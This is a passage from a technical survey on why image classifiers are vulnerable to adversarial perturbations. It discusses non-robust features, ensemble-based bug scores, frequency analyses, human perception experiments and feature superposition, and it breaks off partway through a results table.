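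His title refers to Nelson Goodman's puzzle about "grue", an invented colour that means green before a certain date and blue after it. Every emerald examined so far has been both green and grue, so we cannot decide from the observations alone which word to use for predictions. Nakkiran's charge that the definition of non-robust features is vacuous has the same structure, since a robust feature and its non-robust twin agree on all the data. The philosopher W. V. Quine answered Goodman that evolution gave people a sense of similarity that favours useful properties such as green. Buckner pointed out that this justifies some trust in the patterns people notice but gives no reason to dismiss the ones they miss. For example, some birds have a fourth kind of colour receptor and can see contrasts in plumage that looks uniformly dark to us, and those contrasts matter in courtship.

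Buckner proposed three ways to tell artefacts from real but invisible patterns: finding out which design choices produce which features, checking whether a feature turns up under many different methods, and intervening on the feature. Altering the aura would not change the forest. But if a network predicted how proteins fold from some inscrutable pattern along the chain, and chemists could produce a chosen fold by altering that pattern, the pattern would be hard to call an artefact. Buckner granted that the intervention test may be too strict for some sciences.

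The experiment by Li and colleagues is a form of the second check, and its results are mixed. Non-robust features persist when the random start or architecture changes and, going by early transfer results on MNIST, when the training sample changes, but many do not persist when the training objective changes. Buckner foresaw this difficulty, since one does not know what to vary without knowing which choices create which features. He also held that what counts as an artefact depends on the purpose; a film director, for example, may want a lens flare. The difference between an artefact and a property of the cell is crucial to a biologist who hopes to learn something from a network, but it matters less for explaining why classifiers fail under attack, because standard training still favours using an artefact that predicts the label.

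### Scoring each example against an ensemble

Nakkiran showed that both kinds of adversarial example exist, but not how often an ordinary attack produces each. Crawford and colleagues devised a score for this. For each network they attack, they train four more with the same architecture, data and procedure but different random starts, and average the four outputs. Writing f̃ for this average, x for the original picture and x′ for the perturbed one, the score is

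JS( f̃(x), f̃(x′) ) / ρ.

JS is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are and equals zero when they are identical. The divisor ρ is the average JS distance between ordinary pictures from the two classes concerned. A score of 1 means the perturbation changed the ensemble's output as much as swapping in a real picture of the other class would. A score near 0 means the ensemble's output hardly changed, so the perturbation exploits something peculiar to the attacked network. Crawford and colleagues call such cases adversarial bugs.

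Suppose there are only two classes, and the ensemble gives the right one 99% probability on ordinary pictures. If a perturbation lowers this to 95%, the score is already about 0.11, and if it lowers it to 50%, the score is about 0.55. The highest cut-off that Crawford and colleagues report for bugs, 0.10, is therefore strict. Many examples above it would not fool the ensemble, so attributing them all to non-robust features would be a mistake. Crawford and colleagues expect a continuous range between the two kinds.

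The following results are from a 100-step ℓ∞ attack on a ResNet50 with standard training on CIFAR-10. The shares count only attacks that changed the network's answer.

| Budget | Accuracy under attack | Successful attacks scoring below 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 66.5% | 64.3% |
| 3/255 | 3.7% | 39.6% |
| 5/255 | 0.7% | 14.5% |
| 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.2% |

At the smallest budget, most successful attacks were bugs, but only about a third of the pictures could be attacked successfully. As a share of all test pictures, bugs rose from roughly a fifth at 1/255 to more than a third at 3/255, then fell. In a second dataset, SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers, bugs also declined as a share of successful attacks, but at somewhat larger budgets, from 34.7% at 3/255 to 1.2% at 16/255.

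The 0.2% describes what an ordinary attack produces at 8/255, not how common bugs are at that budget. Nakkiran searched for bugs directly and found one for nearly every picture. Crawford and colleagues concluded that gradient attacks tend to use predictive patterns once the budget is large enough to change them. A larger perturbation also disturbs the ensemble more, so an example that combines a bug with a predictive pattern can pass the cut-off even if the bug alone would have fooled the network.

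Another limitation is that the ensemble's members train on the same pictures as the attacked network, so they may overfit in the same ways. A perturbation that exploits this shared overfitting would get a high score even though its pattern predicts nothing on new pictures. The score separates quirks of one training run from what several runs have in common, which is close to the distinction between bugs and features but not identical. Crawford and colleagues also warn that the score may fail where performance varies a lot between runs.

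Adversarial training helped against both kinds. At 8/255, the adversarially trained ResNet50 still classified 61.6% of pictures correctly, and 36.6% of the successful attacks on it were bugs. The share of bugs dropped to 3.5% only at 32/255, when the model's accuracy had fallen to 1.4%.

### Flat minima remove bugs and leave the features

Crawford and colleagues noticed that bugs sit in sharp dips of the loss. When they moved a picture a little in random directions, the loss for the adversarial label rose steeply around a bug, but only as gently as around an ordinary picture when the attack had moved predictive patterns. This suggested a connection with sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that looks for weights at which the loss stays low even if the weights change slightly. It minimises

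max over ‖e‖ < r of L(w + e),

where w are the network's weights and e is a perturbation of them, up to some size r. Adversarial training has the same form but perturbs the picture.

*On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training* (2024) reported that sharpness-aware minimisation improves accuracy on both ordinary and attacked pictures, and argued that it does so by shifting weight onto robust features. The argument is based on a model like that of Tsipras and colleagues, with one strong feature and many weak ones.

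Crawford and colleagues checked this with their ensembles and also found some extra robustness at small budgets. Accuracy rose from 66.5% to 79.1% at 1/255 and from 3.7% to 7.5% at 3/255, but did not improve at 5/255. The share of bugs among successful attacks at 1/255 fell from 64.3% to 27.8%. They then measured how large a perturbation must be to fool the network through patterns the ensemble shares, taking the gradient from the ensemble and checking success on the network. The average ℓ2 length was 0.38 after standard training, 0.38 after sharpness-aware minimisation and 1.61 after adversarial training. On SVHN the first two figures were 0.65 and 0.59.

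If sharpness-aware minimisation led networks to learn more robust features, the second length should have moved towards the third, but it did not change. The method seems to remove quirks of individual networks and leave the fragile patterns they share intact. That would also explain why it does not lower accuracy on ordinary pictures, whereas adversarial training, which removes useful patterns, does.

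### The robust dataset under stronger attacks

Ilyas and colleagues also offered as evidence a network that became fairly robust through standard training on their "robust" set. Tsilivis, Su and Kempe (2022), in *Can we achieve robustness from data alone?*, came to doubt this evidence after their own method failed. They had optimised a set of training pictures directly so that a model trained on them in the standard way would resist attack. A small network trained on their version of MNIST classified 97% of digits correctly under projected gradient descent but none under AutoAttack, a battery of four attacks, not all of which use gradients.

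Tsilivis and colleagues then rebuilt the robust set from an adversarially trained ResNet50 and trained four kinds of network on it, with the same outcome. At a perturbation size of 8/255, the smallest network had 52.9% accuracy under projected gradient descent but 0% under AutoAttack, where none of the four exceeded 0.4%. Adversarially trained versions of the same networks kept between 19% and 35%. Tsilivis and colleagues attributed the misleadingly high accuracy under projected gradient descent to overconfidence. Each network's predictions were so confident around the images it classified correctly that the loss and its gradient were almost zero, so a gradient attack had no direction to follow.

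Li and colleagues objected that Tsilivis and colleagues had trained without the usual random flips and crops. With these, a supervised network trained on a robust set kept 12.4% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255, against 4.3% without them. Under an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 it kept 19.5%, close to the 21.9% that Ilyas and colleagues had reported for that budget. So the original measurement was real, but it used a small budget. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 permits changes more than three times as long in ℓ2 norm. Robust sets helped networks trained without labels even less, and a contrastive network kept 0.23% at 4/255.

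Crawford and colleagues repeated the comparison with a ResNet50 and an ℓ∞ attack:

| Training | No attack | 3/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, original pictures | 94.1% | 3.7% | 0.7% |
| Adversarial, original pictures | 87.8% | 83.2% | 61.6% |
| Standard, robust set | 84.5% | 42.2% | 2.0% |

Their attack follows gradients, so vanishing gradients cannot explain the gap between 2.0% and 61.6%. There are two other proposed explanations. Li and colleagues took the gap as a sign that robust features are not enough, because some of the weakness lies in the model and only a method such as adversarial training can remove it. If so, most successful attacks should be bugs. But Crawford and colleagues found that at 8/255 only 9.6% of successful attacks scored below 0.10. Most successful attacks changed patterns that all the networks trained on the robust set had learned.

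They therefore proposed that non-robust features had come back. To check this, they used the new network to build a second robust set by the same procedure as the first. The pictures in the first set visibly resemble the class on their label, but those in the second mostly look like the random pictures they started from, as they do in the non-robust set. The new network was therefore apparently using patterns that people cannot make out. Crawford and colleagues suggest that this can happen because a robust feature may be made up of many useful non-robust ones. A picture that contains the robust feature also contains these parts, and standard training does not stop a network from learning them separately.

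This second explanation fits the scores better at 8/255. At 3/255, where 40.3% of the successful attacks were bugs, both causes probably contribute. Either way, the set contains more than the robust features Ilyas and colleagues intended. A weaker form of their broader claim, that the dataset is partly responsible for fragility, still holds. Changing only the pictures raised accuracy from 3.7% to 42.2% at 3/255 but made almost no difference at 8/255.

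## Measurements of the perturbations and tests on human viewers

If Ilyas and colleagues are right, ordinary photographs should contain patterns that predict the label but that people do not notice. One way to look for them is to separate a picture by spatial frequency with a Fourier transform, which writes the picture as a sum of waves. Low-frequency waves change gradually across the picture and carry its broad shapes and shading, while high-frequency waves alternate every few pixels and carry sharp edges and fine texture. Natural photographs have most of their contrast in the low frequencies, so high-frequency directions tend to have low variance. People also find them hard to see.

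### Classifying from frequencies that people barely see

Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, trained and tested networks on ImageNet pictures filtered to keep only the highest frequencies. The filtered pictures were nearly invisible, and the researchers had to rescale the pixel values to display them. The networks still classified more than 50% of them correctly, whereas guessing among ImageNet's 1,000 classes would give 0.1%. When the filter kept only low frequencies, leaving simple blobs of colour, accuracy was above 30%.

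No attack produced these patterns, so the result is separate evidence that photographs contain predictive information people overlook. Engstrom and colleagues welcomed it as support for their view that models will use any useful feature, even one that people can't understand. They added that most researchers had blamed sensitivity to noise on flaws such as poor margins and had expected better models not to have it.

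The filtering experiment shows that a network can learn from high frequencies alone. In *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2019) trained a ResNet18 on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures, which contain both low and high frequencies, then split test pictures into a low-frequency and a high-frequency part. In eight pictures they show, the network mislabels the low-frequency part, which looks almost the same as the original to a person, but correctly labels the high-frequency part, in which a person can barely make out anything.

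Wang and colleagues picked those eight pictures to illustrate the effect, but in their broader measurements low frequencies were more useful for training. They trained networks on either the low or the high frequencies alone and tested them on complete pictures. Training on low frequencies gave between 62% and 77% accuracy, depending on the cutoff. Training on high frequencies gave 20% at the cutoff that kept the most of them and between 9% and 13% at the others, where guessing gives 10%. This test is harder than that of Yin and colleagues, who filtered the test pictures too. A network trained only on fine detail may fail on a complete picture because the unfamiliar low frequencies outweigh the detail, even if the detail is informative.

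When Wang and colleagues trained a network on correct labels, it learned low-frequency patterns first and high-frequency ones later. With shuffled labels, which a network can only memorise, it did not learn low-frequency patterns first. They suspected that batch normalisation helps a network pick up high-frequency patterns because it evens out the sizes of strong and weak signals. In line with this, batch normalisation helped less when they trained on low frequencies alone.

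### Why "high-frequency" is too simple

Several proposed defences treated adversarial perturbations as high-frequency noise and tried to filter them out with JPEG compression, which discards fine detail. These defences failed, and Yin and colleagues explained why by measuring which frequencies a network is sensitive to. They added one wave at a time to CIFAR-10 test pictures, at an ℓ2 size of 4, well above the usual budget of 0.5. A network with standard training made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies, so an attacker who cannot use the high frequencies still has many others to use.

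Yin and colleagues also used projected gradient descent to perturb every test picture and measured the frequencies of the perturbations. Perturbations for the standard network were spread across all frequencies, so they had a larger share of high frequencies than photographs do. Perturbations for an adversarially trained network were concentrated in the low frequencies, much as photographs are, which suggests that adversarial training had changed which frequencies the network was most vulnerable to.

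This shift can also lower accuracy on images that haven't been attacked. On a version of CIFAR-10 with common image defects, adversarial training raised accuracy under impulse noise, a high-frequency defect, from 54% to 69%, but lowered it under fog, a low-frequency defect, from 90% to 73%. Some of that drop reflects the network's lower accuracy on clean pictures, which fell from 96% to 87%, but the loss under fog was nearly twice as large.

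Frequency doesn't fully explain the effect of fog. Two disturbances can have the same frequencies arranged very differently. Yin and colleagues trained a network on random noise with the same average frequencies as fog, expecting this to improve its accuracy on foggy images. Instead, its accuracy under the heaviest fog dropped from 74% to 46%.

Wang and colleagues tried to make a standard network ignore high frequencies by smoothing its kernels, without retraining it. Kernels are small grids of weights that the first layer of an image network slides across the picture. In a smooth kernel, neighbouring weights are similar, so the kernel responds weakly to fine detail. They tried this because adversarially trained networks tend to have smooth kernels.

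| Network | No attack | Projected gradient descent, ε = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 85.6% | 0.3% |
| Standard, kernels smoothed | 63.1% | 8.6% |
| Adversarially trained | 70.7% | 40.3% |

Smoothing reduced accuracy more than adversarial training did and gave only a fraction of the robustness. Smooth kernels seem to be one effect of adversarial training, and copying them does not reproduce its other effects.

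In *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023) used the Fourier transform of a model's gradient to measure its sensitivity to different frequencies. They found that the frequencies a model is sensitive to depend on the dataset, the training method and the architecture.

### Do attacks use low-variance directions?

Principal components measure variance more directly than frequencies do. In *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) whitened each picture, rescaling its coefficients on the principal components so that ordinary pictures vary about equally along each one. Adversarial pictures had unusually large coefficients on the lowest-ranked components, along which ordinary pictures barely vary before this rescaling.

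Hendrycks and Gimpel turned this into a detector that used only the spread of the last coefficients, from the 2,500th onwards for CIFAR-10. They scored it by the probability that an adversarial picture gets a higher value than a clean one, so guessing scores 50%. On CIFAR-10 the detector scored 100% against the fast gradient sign method and 92.8% against an attack with many small steps. When they required the attack to keep the spread within the normal range, the attack failed on 92% of CIFAR-10 pictures.

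*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) traced this result on MNIST to border pixels that are nearly always zero in real digits. On CIFAR, using another attack, it found no detectable difference between real and adversarial images.

Even where the detector works, its success is not evidence that changes in the low-ranked components fool the network. Suppose an attack changes every pixel value by 10/255, or about 0.04, and the change is spread evenly over all the components. Each coefficient then moves by about 0.04. If ordinary pictures have a standard deviation of 0.004 along a late component, the shift there is ten standard deviations, but along a component with a standard deviation of 1 the same shift is too small to detect. Random noise of the same size would also set off the detector, yet it seldom changes a network's answer.

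Finding the directions that fool a network requires examining its responses. In *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018) studied the boundary between each class and the rest. They moved pictures to the boundary, measured how sharply it curves in each direction, and averaged the results over many pictures. Along most directions the boundary is nearly flat, and moving a picture along them hardly affects any class score. Along the few directions in which it curves strongly, a large enough step moves nearly any picture into or out of a particular class. For example, adding a faint diamond-shaped striping makes the network classify a deer, or almost anything else, as a frog.

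They then kept only the test pictures' components along chosen directions. In many of their networks, keeping a fairly small number of the most curved directions preserved most of the accuracy, while keeping the same number of flat directions preserved little of it. Three kinds of adversarial perturbation lay mostly along those same curved directions.

Jetley and colleagues also ran the test in reverse. They collected perturbations made by DeepFool, an attack that looks for the smallest change that alters the label, and ranked directions by how much these perturbations used them. Ordinary pictures projected onto the top-ranked directions kept much of the information the network needed to classify them. The directions an attack exploits are therefore largely those the network uses to recognise unaltered photographs.

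A further experiment restricted DeepFool to changing a picture only within a chosen set of directions. The attack needed the smallest changes when a person could still recognise the object in the picture projected onto those directions, and large changes when the projected picture was unrecognisable. Part of this is automatic, because adding directions to a set retains more of the picture and also gives the attacker more options. Still, if attacks mainly exploited directions in which photographs barely vary, DeepFool should have worked well in sets that retain almost nothing of the picture, and it did not.

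This agrees with the theory that a non-robust direction doesn't have to have low variance. It also agrees with Goh's plot of trucks and frogs, in which no single low-variance component predicted the label well.

Jetley and colleagues concluded that a defence which suppresses these directions must lose accuracy. As an example, they shrank 2,000 ImageNet pictures from 227 to 100 pixels a side and enlarged them again before giving them to AlexNet. Accuracy fell from 57.8% to 48.1%. Perturbations made for the unprotected network changed its answer for only 42% of the pictures, down from 100%. But multiplying the same perturbations by ten raised the figure to 88%, and they were still only about 1.5% as long as a typical picture. An attack designed for the network with the resizing step included was as effective as before.

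These measurements covered only ordinary attacks. They might give different results for the perturbations that Nakkiran designed to fool one network and no others.

### Are non-robust features parts of robust ones?

Non-robust features may not be separate from the ones people use if the directions that matter to an attacker overlap with those that contain the recognisable object. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, distinguished two possibilities. A non-robust feature might respond to an artefact of the dataset unrelated to the visible object, or to a small piece of something visible, such as the texture of a dog's nose, which a perturbation can alter without changing the dog's overall shape. They call features of the second kind entangled with robust features.

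Springer and colleagues combined two of Ilyas and colleagues' procedures to test whether robust and non-robust features are related. They trained a network on perturbed, relabelled pictures to make it learn non-robust features. They then tested it on pictures rebuilt from the activations of an adversarially trained network, which should contain only robust features. If the two kinds of feature were unrelated, the rebuilt pictures should contain nothing the network could use to classify them.

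| Training labels | CIFAR-10, ordinary test | CIFAR-10, rebuilt test | ImageNet-9, ordinary test | ImageNet-9, rebuilt test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random targets | 46.8% | 21–23% | 49.2% | 24–31% |
| Fixed targets | 21.9% | 11–14% | 38.3% | 22–24% |
| Guessing | 10% | 10% | 11.1% | 11.1% |

The ranges cover test sets rebuilt from networks with four levels of robustness. ImageNet-9 is Restricted ImageNet with pictures reduced to 64 by 64 pixels.

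The fixed targets are again the stricter test, because without entanglement a network trained on them should score below chance on the rebuilt pictures. On ImageNet-9 the network scored about twice chance, which is fairly good evidence of entanglement. On CIFAR-10 it scored only one to four percentage points above chance, which is weak evidence.

A network could also score above chance by using non-robust patterns, which Crawford and colleagues' results suggest are still present in rebuilt pictures. But they explain those patterns by saying that robust features have fragile parts, which is itself a form of entanglement. The two studies support each other on this point, though neither identified the fragile parts.

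Results from Springer and colleagues also suggest that the most fragile features differ more between networks, while features with a little robustness are common to many of them. An ordinary ResNet50 correctly classified 58.3% of pictures rebuilt from another standard ResNet50. This rose to 79.9% when the pictures were rebuilt from a very slightly robust network, adversarially trained with an ℓ2 budget of 1/16. Targeted adversarial examples made on such a network also fooled other architectures far more often than those made on a standard one.

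### People who see a picture for 63 milliseconds

Patterns that many networks respond to may also affect people. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) tested this with perturbations designed to transfer as widely as possible. They attacked ten ImageNet networks at once, each with an added first layer that blurred the picture towards its edges, as the human retina does. The ℓ∞ limit was 32/255, eight times the usual one for ImageNet, so the perturbations were visible on the screen. People still named the original object when given time.

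Thirty-eight people took part. In each trial they saw a picture for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by ten flashes of random black-and-white patterns, which interrupt visual processing. They then chose between two classes, such as cat and dog. Some pictures were clean, some had a perturbation towards the other class, and some had the same perturbation turned upside down. The upside-down version controls for the possibility that any perturbation of that size makes a picture harder to recognise. It changed the answers of two networks outside the original ten on fewer than 1.5% of pictures.

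The table shows how many people were less accurate on adversarial pictures than on each of the other two kinds.

| Classes | Less accurate than on clean pictures | Less accurate than with the perturbation upside down |
|---|---|---|
| Cat or dog | 29 of 35 | 22 of 35 |
| Spider or snake | 19 of 24 | 16 of 24 |
| Broccoli or cabbage | 21 of 32 | 23 of 32 |

If the orientation of the perturbation had made no difference, about half the people in the last column would have done worse, but between 63% and 72% did. Over all trials, the difference was highly significant for pets and vegetables (p < 0.001) and borderline for spiders and snakes (p = 0.05). The effect is modest and much weaker than in networks. The same attacks succeeded between 57% and 89% of the time against the two networks that Elsayed and colleagues had not used to make them.

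In another condition, both available answers were wrong. For example, people might see an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog" and have to choose between cat and dog. In all three groups of classes, they chose the targeted class significantly more often than half the time. Poorer image quality cannot explain this, because it would not favour one wrong answer over the other. The bias was significant only when people answered quickly.

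Elsayed and colleagues offered two explanations for why people with unlimited time resist these perturbations. The brain's many feedback connections, which the networks lack, may make human vision more robust once they have time to act. Alternatively, people may be just as vulnerable to perturbations of some other kind, which attacks on networks without feedback do not produce. Their experiment cannot show which explanation is correct.

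### Guessing the machine's answer

Zhou and Firestone (2018), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, showed people images that a network had misclassified, with no time limit. In most of the eight experiments, they asked participants to guess the machine's answer. Nobody had designed these images with human vision in mind. Each experiment had about 200 participants, except the one with three-dimensional objects, which had 400.

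| Images | Choice offered | People who agreed with the machine more than chance | Images with agreement above chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract patterns | Machine's label or a random one | 98% | 94% |
| Abstract patterns | Machine's first or second choice | 91% | 71% |
| Abstract patterns | All 48 labels | 88% | 79% |
| Coloured static | Which of eight images fits a label | 81% | 100% |
| Altered digits | Which other digit the machine saw | 89% | 73% |
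| Photographs with an altered corner | Machine's label or a random one | 87% | 100% |
| Objects with an added texture | Machine's label or a random one | 83% | 78% |

These percentages make the agreement look stronger than it is, because someone who chose the machine's label slightly more often than chance counts as much as someone who always chose it. In the first experiment, people chose the machine's label 74% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. When people could choose from all 48 labels, the machine's label was among their five most popular answers for 63% of the images.

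People can also agree with the machine for superficial reasons. Zhou and Firestone pointed out that a person may prefer "bagel" to "pinwheel" for an orange-yellow blob just because bagels are that colour. To make such shortcuts less useful, they added a comparison between the machine's first and second choices, which for the blob were "bagel" and "pretzel", and agreement fell.

In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) reanalysed data from a prominent study of this kind and ran five new experiments, controlling for how researchers generate and select the images. Agreement between people and networks was much weaker and more variable than earlier reports had suggested, and it depended on the images and the design of the experiment. Some well-known methods of generating images produced no agreement at all. These results undermine the general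 claim that people can decipher adversarial images, though people may still be able to decipher some of them.

Most of this dispute concerns images that are not adversarial examples in the usual sense. The abstract patterns and the static never looked like any object, so there was no correct label to preserve. The altered digits and photographs are closer to the usual kind, but their changes were easy to see, and those to the digits covered up to 14% of a digit's pixels. Zhou and Firestone doubted that anyone could see a gibbon in the famous panda picture, even with only two labels to choose from.

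In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) found that subtle changes to natural photographs, which a viewer might dismiss as a harmless flaw, influence people's perception as well as a network's. This makes it harder to attribute the earlier findings entirely to conspicuous perturbations or odd images. But influencing perception is a weaker effect than causing a misclassification, because a perturbation can make people slightly more likely to pick one of two answers over many trials while every one of them still recognises the object.

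### When people see the change too

Robustness benchmarks count an answer as correct when it matches the original picture's label, which is fair only if people would still give the perturbed picture that label. If an attack makes a cat look like a dog to people, a classifier that answers "dog" loses a point. A perfect score would then require the classifier to disagree with human judgement, so the highest sensible score is below 100%. Finding that score requires human judgements of the attacked pictures as well as better models. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) combines the two kinds of study.

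Perturbations at the other extreme are invisible under any conditions. Zhou and Firestone noted that the change in a picture like the panda is often too small to alter how a monitor displays even one pixel. They argued that missing such a change may reflect the limits of eyes and screens more than how people recognise objects. A person who can't see a pattern that faint might still find it meaningful if it were stronger.

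Magnifying a perturbation is a rough way to check whether it contains anything people recognise, and the result depends on how the attack was made. Elsayed and colleagues noted that the panda perturbation has no recognisable structure even when magnified. Attacks that have to work on many networks, or from many viewpoints, can produce such structure. One that makes networks classify a cat as a computer adds features that look like parts of a computer. In an informal demonstration with a cat that already looked a little like a dog, Elsayed and colleagues found that the perturbed picture looked more like a dog as they raised the number of attacked networks from one to ten, and less like one when they removed the layer that imitates the retina.

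"Imperceptible" patterns are of at least two kinds. Some are meaningful to people but too weak for them to notice, and others are meaningless at any strength. Attacks designed to fool many networks at once tend to produce more of the first kind, presumably because exploiting a quirk of one network doesn't help fool the others. However, a pattern that many networks respond to may still mean nothing to people, because networks trained in similar ways can all learn to use fine detail that human vision ignores.

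## Evidence from inside networks: overlapping features

An adversarial perturbation has to change particular activations in the network before the label changes, even if it looks like noise in the pixels. Some interpretability researchers think it does this by exploiting superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. "Feature" here is used in the interpretability sense of a direction in the network's activations.

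Suppose a layer represents k features with values f₁ to f_k, and feature i has a direction wᵢ of length 1. The layer's activation vector h is the sum of the directions, each multiplied by its feature's value. A later layer can read feature i by computing

wᵢ·h = fᵢ + Σ fⱼ(wᵢ·wⱼ),

where the sum runs over all the other features. That sum is the interference. If the directions are perpendicular, every wᵢ·wⱼ is zero and the readout is exact. But a space of d dimensions has room for only d perpendicular directions, so if k is larger than d, some of them must overlap.

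Networks can tolerate the overlap because most features are absent from most inputs. A photograph shows only a few of the things a network can recognise, so most of the fⱼ are zero and the interference is usually small. A ReLU with a slightly negative bias can remove most of it. In the simplest case, two features share one dimension and point in opposite directions, so that h = f₁ − f₂. The sign of h indicates which feature is present, and the readout fails only when both are. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), a ReLU recovers nearly all of the features' variance as they become rarer, whereas a linear readout never recovers more than half.

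### How small changes add up

An adversary can produce combinations of features that ordinary inputs never contain. Suppose it can add a small amount δⱼ to every feature, and the list of changes has an ℓ2 length of at most ε. Ignoring the ReLU, the readout of feature i changes by Σ δⱼ(wⱼ·wᵢ), where the sum now includes feature i itself. The change is largest when each δⱼ is proportional to the overlap wⱼ·wᵢ, and it then equals ε times the square root of the summed squared overlaps. If the k directions are spread evenly over the d dimensions, the squared overlaps add up to k/d, so the largest change is

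ε√(k/d).

For 100 features in 20 dimensions, this is 2.24ε. Without overlap, it would be ε, because the adversary could change the readout only by changing feature i.

In this example the squared overlaps add up to 5. Feature i contributes 1 and the other 99 features contribute 4, so a typical overlap is about 0.2. The best perturbation changes feature i by 0.45ε and each of the others by about 0.09ε. Those 99 small changes produce 80% of the change in feature i's readout. An adversary that could not change feature i could still move its readout by 2ε. The arithmetic is the same as in the linear argument of Goodfellow and colleagues, with features in place of pixels.

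### Toy models of superposition

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, proposed a link between adversarial examples and superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions. Their toy network compresses a list of feature values x into fewer dimensions and is trained to rebuild it as ReLU(WᵀWx + b), where the columns of W are the feature directions and b is a list of biases. The trained network stores more features when they are rarer. Each row of WᵀW shows how one readout depends on all the features. Without superposition, a row contains a 1 for its own feature and zeros elsewhere, but superposition replaces the zeros with small positive and negative numbers, which an adversary can use to change the readout through other features. More training data would not help, because overlapping directions are the best solution for rare features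 even with unlimited data.

Elhage and colleagues attacked these networks with perturbations up to a tenth as long as the average input. Gradient attacks had trouble with the rarest features, because the ReLUs were off 99% of the time and gave no gradient to follow. The researchers therefore used WᵀW to calculate the best perturbation for each readout, as in the example above, and kept the most damaging one. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and closely followed the number of features per dimension, which they measured as the sum of the squared weights divided by the number of hidden dimensions. They were "hesitant to speculate" about adversarial examples in practice, and acknowledged that there are compelling explanations that do not involve superposition.

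This experiment shows that vulnerability and superposition rise together, but a network that stores more features also gives an adversary more features to manipulate. The number of features might therefore matter more than their overlap.

Another objection is that the measure depends on the scale of the weights. In a ReLU classifier without biases, doubling a layer's weights quadruples its "features per dimension" but changes none of its answers, so the measure can't be applied to ordinary image classifiers. This doesn't undermine the toy result, because the toy network uses the same weights to compress and to rebuild and must reproduce the actual values, which makes the size of its weights meaningful. A similar objection is that software usually sets the size of the initial weights according to a layer's width, but Elhage and colleagues changed how rare the features were, not the width.

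Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, ran the experiment in both directions, using 100 features and 20 dimensions. They first trained 30 networks on features present in anywhere from 100% to 10% of inputs, and attacked them with a little noise followed by one gradient step. Vulnerability again rose with superposition, except for a dip when the network arranged its features in opposite pairs. Each feature in such a pair interferes only with its partner, and a positive value of one always lowers the other's readout, which the ReLU can cut off at zero. The dip shows that vulnerability depends on both the number of feature directions and their arrangement.

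Gorton and Lewis then trained new networks on an equal mix of clean and attacked inputs. When features were equally rare, these networks stored fewer features per dimension than the standard ones. In one pair they compared in detail, the standard network had about twice as much interference between features as the robust one. Elhage and colleagues had briefly tried the same kind of training and also found that it reduced superposition, though eliminating superposition took attacks 80% as long as the input. Some of Gorton and Lewis's networks were more robust than expected from their remaining superposition, perhaps because some arrangements of features are less vulnerable to attack than others.

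Making features rarer changes the test inputs as well as the network. Gorton and Lewis argue that this should hide part of the effect, since rare features leave fewer ReLUs active for an attack to work through. The adversarially trained networks are a useful check because they differ in superposition while their ordinary inputs stay the same. But every network had 20 dimensions, so storing more features always meant more overlap, and these experiments cannot separate the effect of storing more features from the effect of overlap.

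Gorton and Lewis also argue that the damage accumulates from layer to layer. In the worked example, the perturbation that moves one readout by 2.24ε also moves many others, and the combined change to all 100 has a length of 5ε. If another layer took these readouts as its input, it would start with a perturbation five times as long as the original. That is an upper limit for a network without ReLUs, and no one has measured how close a trained image classifier comes to it.

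### Controlling the bottleneck

Errors are hard to define when a network's task is to reproduce its input, because changing the input should change the output. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) instead built a classification task in which they could recompute the true class after every attack. Each input is a list of numbers divided into k blocks, one per class, and the true class is the block with the largest sum. A linear network compresses the list into m numbers, the bottleneck, and computes k class scores from them. An attack succeeds only if it changes the network's answer but not the true class.

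The score of class c is w_c·h, where h = W_e x is the compressed input. To make the network answer t instead of s, an adversary has to raise the difference between their scores, which a perturbation δ changes by (w_t − w_s)·W_e δ. The best perturbation under an ℓ2 budget is therefore

δ ∝ W_eᵀ(w_t − w_s).

The trained networks stored each class's evidence along nearly the same direction that they used to read it. The best attack from class s to class t therefore changes the evidence for class c in proportion to w_c·(w_t − w_s), where w_c is the direction for class c. If the class directions are perpendicular, the attack changes only the evidence for s and t, but if they overlap, it also changes the evidence for unrelated classes.

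Stevinson and colleagues illustrate this with three classes in two dimensions. Classes 1 and 2 have directions (1, 0) and (0, 1). If class 3 points along (1, 1)/√2, halfway between them, an attack from class 1 to class 2 doesn't change the evidence for class 3. If class 3 points along (1, −1)/√2, the attack changes the evidence for classes 1, 2 and 3 by −1, +1 and −1.41 in relative terms, so the largest change is to a class that is neither the original answer nor the target. The two networks differ only in how the class directions are arranged.

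Perturbations found by projected gradient descent closely matched the formula. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 for 30 in 10, and 0.92 for 90 in 30. This match is weaker evidence for superposition than it seems, because in a linear network the formula is the gradient of the score difference, so a gradient attack should follow it whether or not the class directions overlap. Shi and colleagues likewise point out that the formula alone does not establish that superposition causes the vulnerability.

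Changing the width of the bottleneck is a better test. The table gives accuracy under attack for two widths.

| Classes per dimension | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck of 2 dimensions | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
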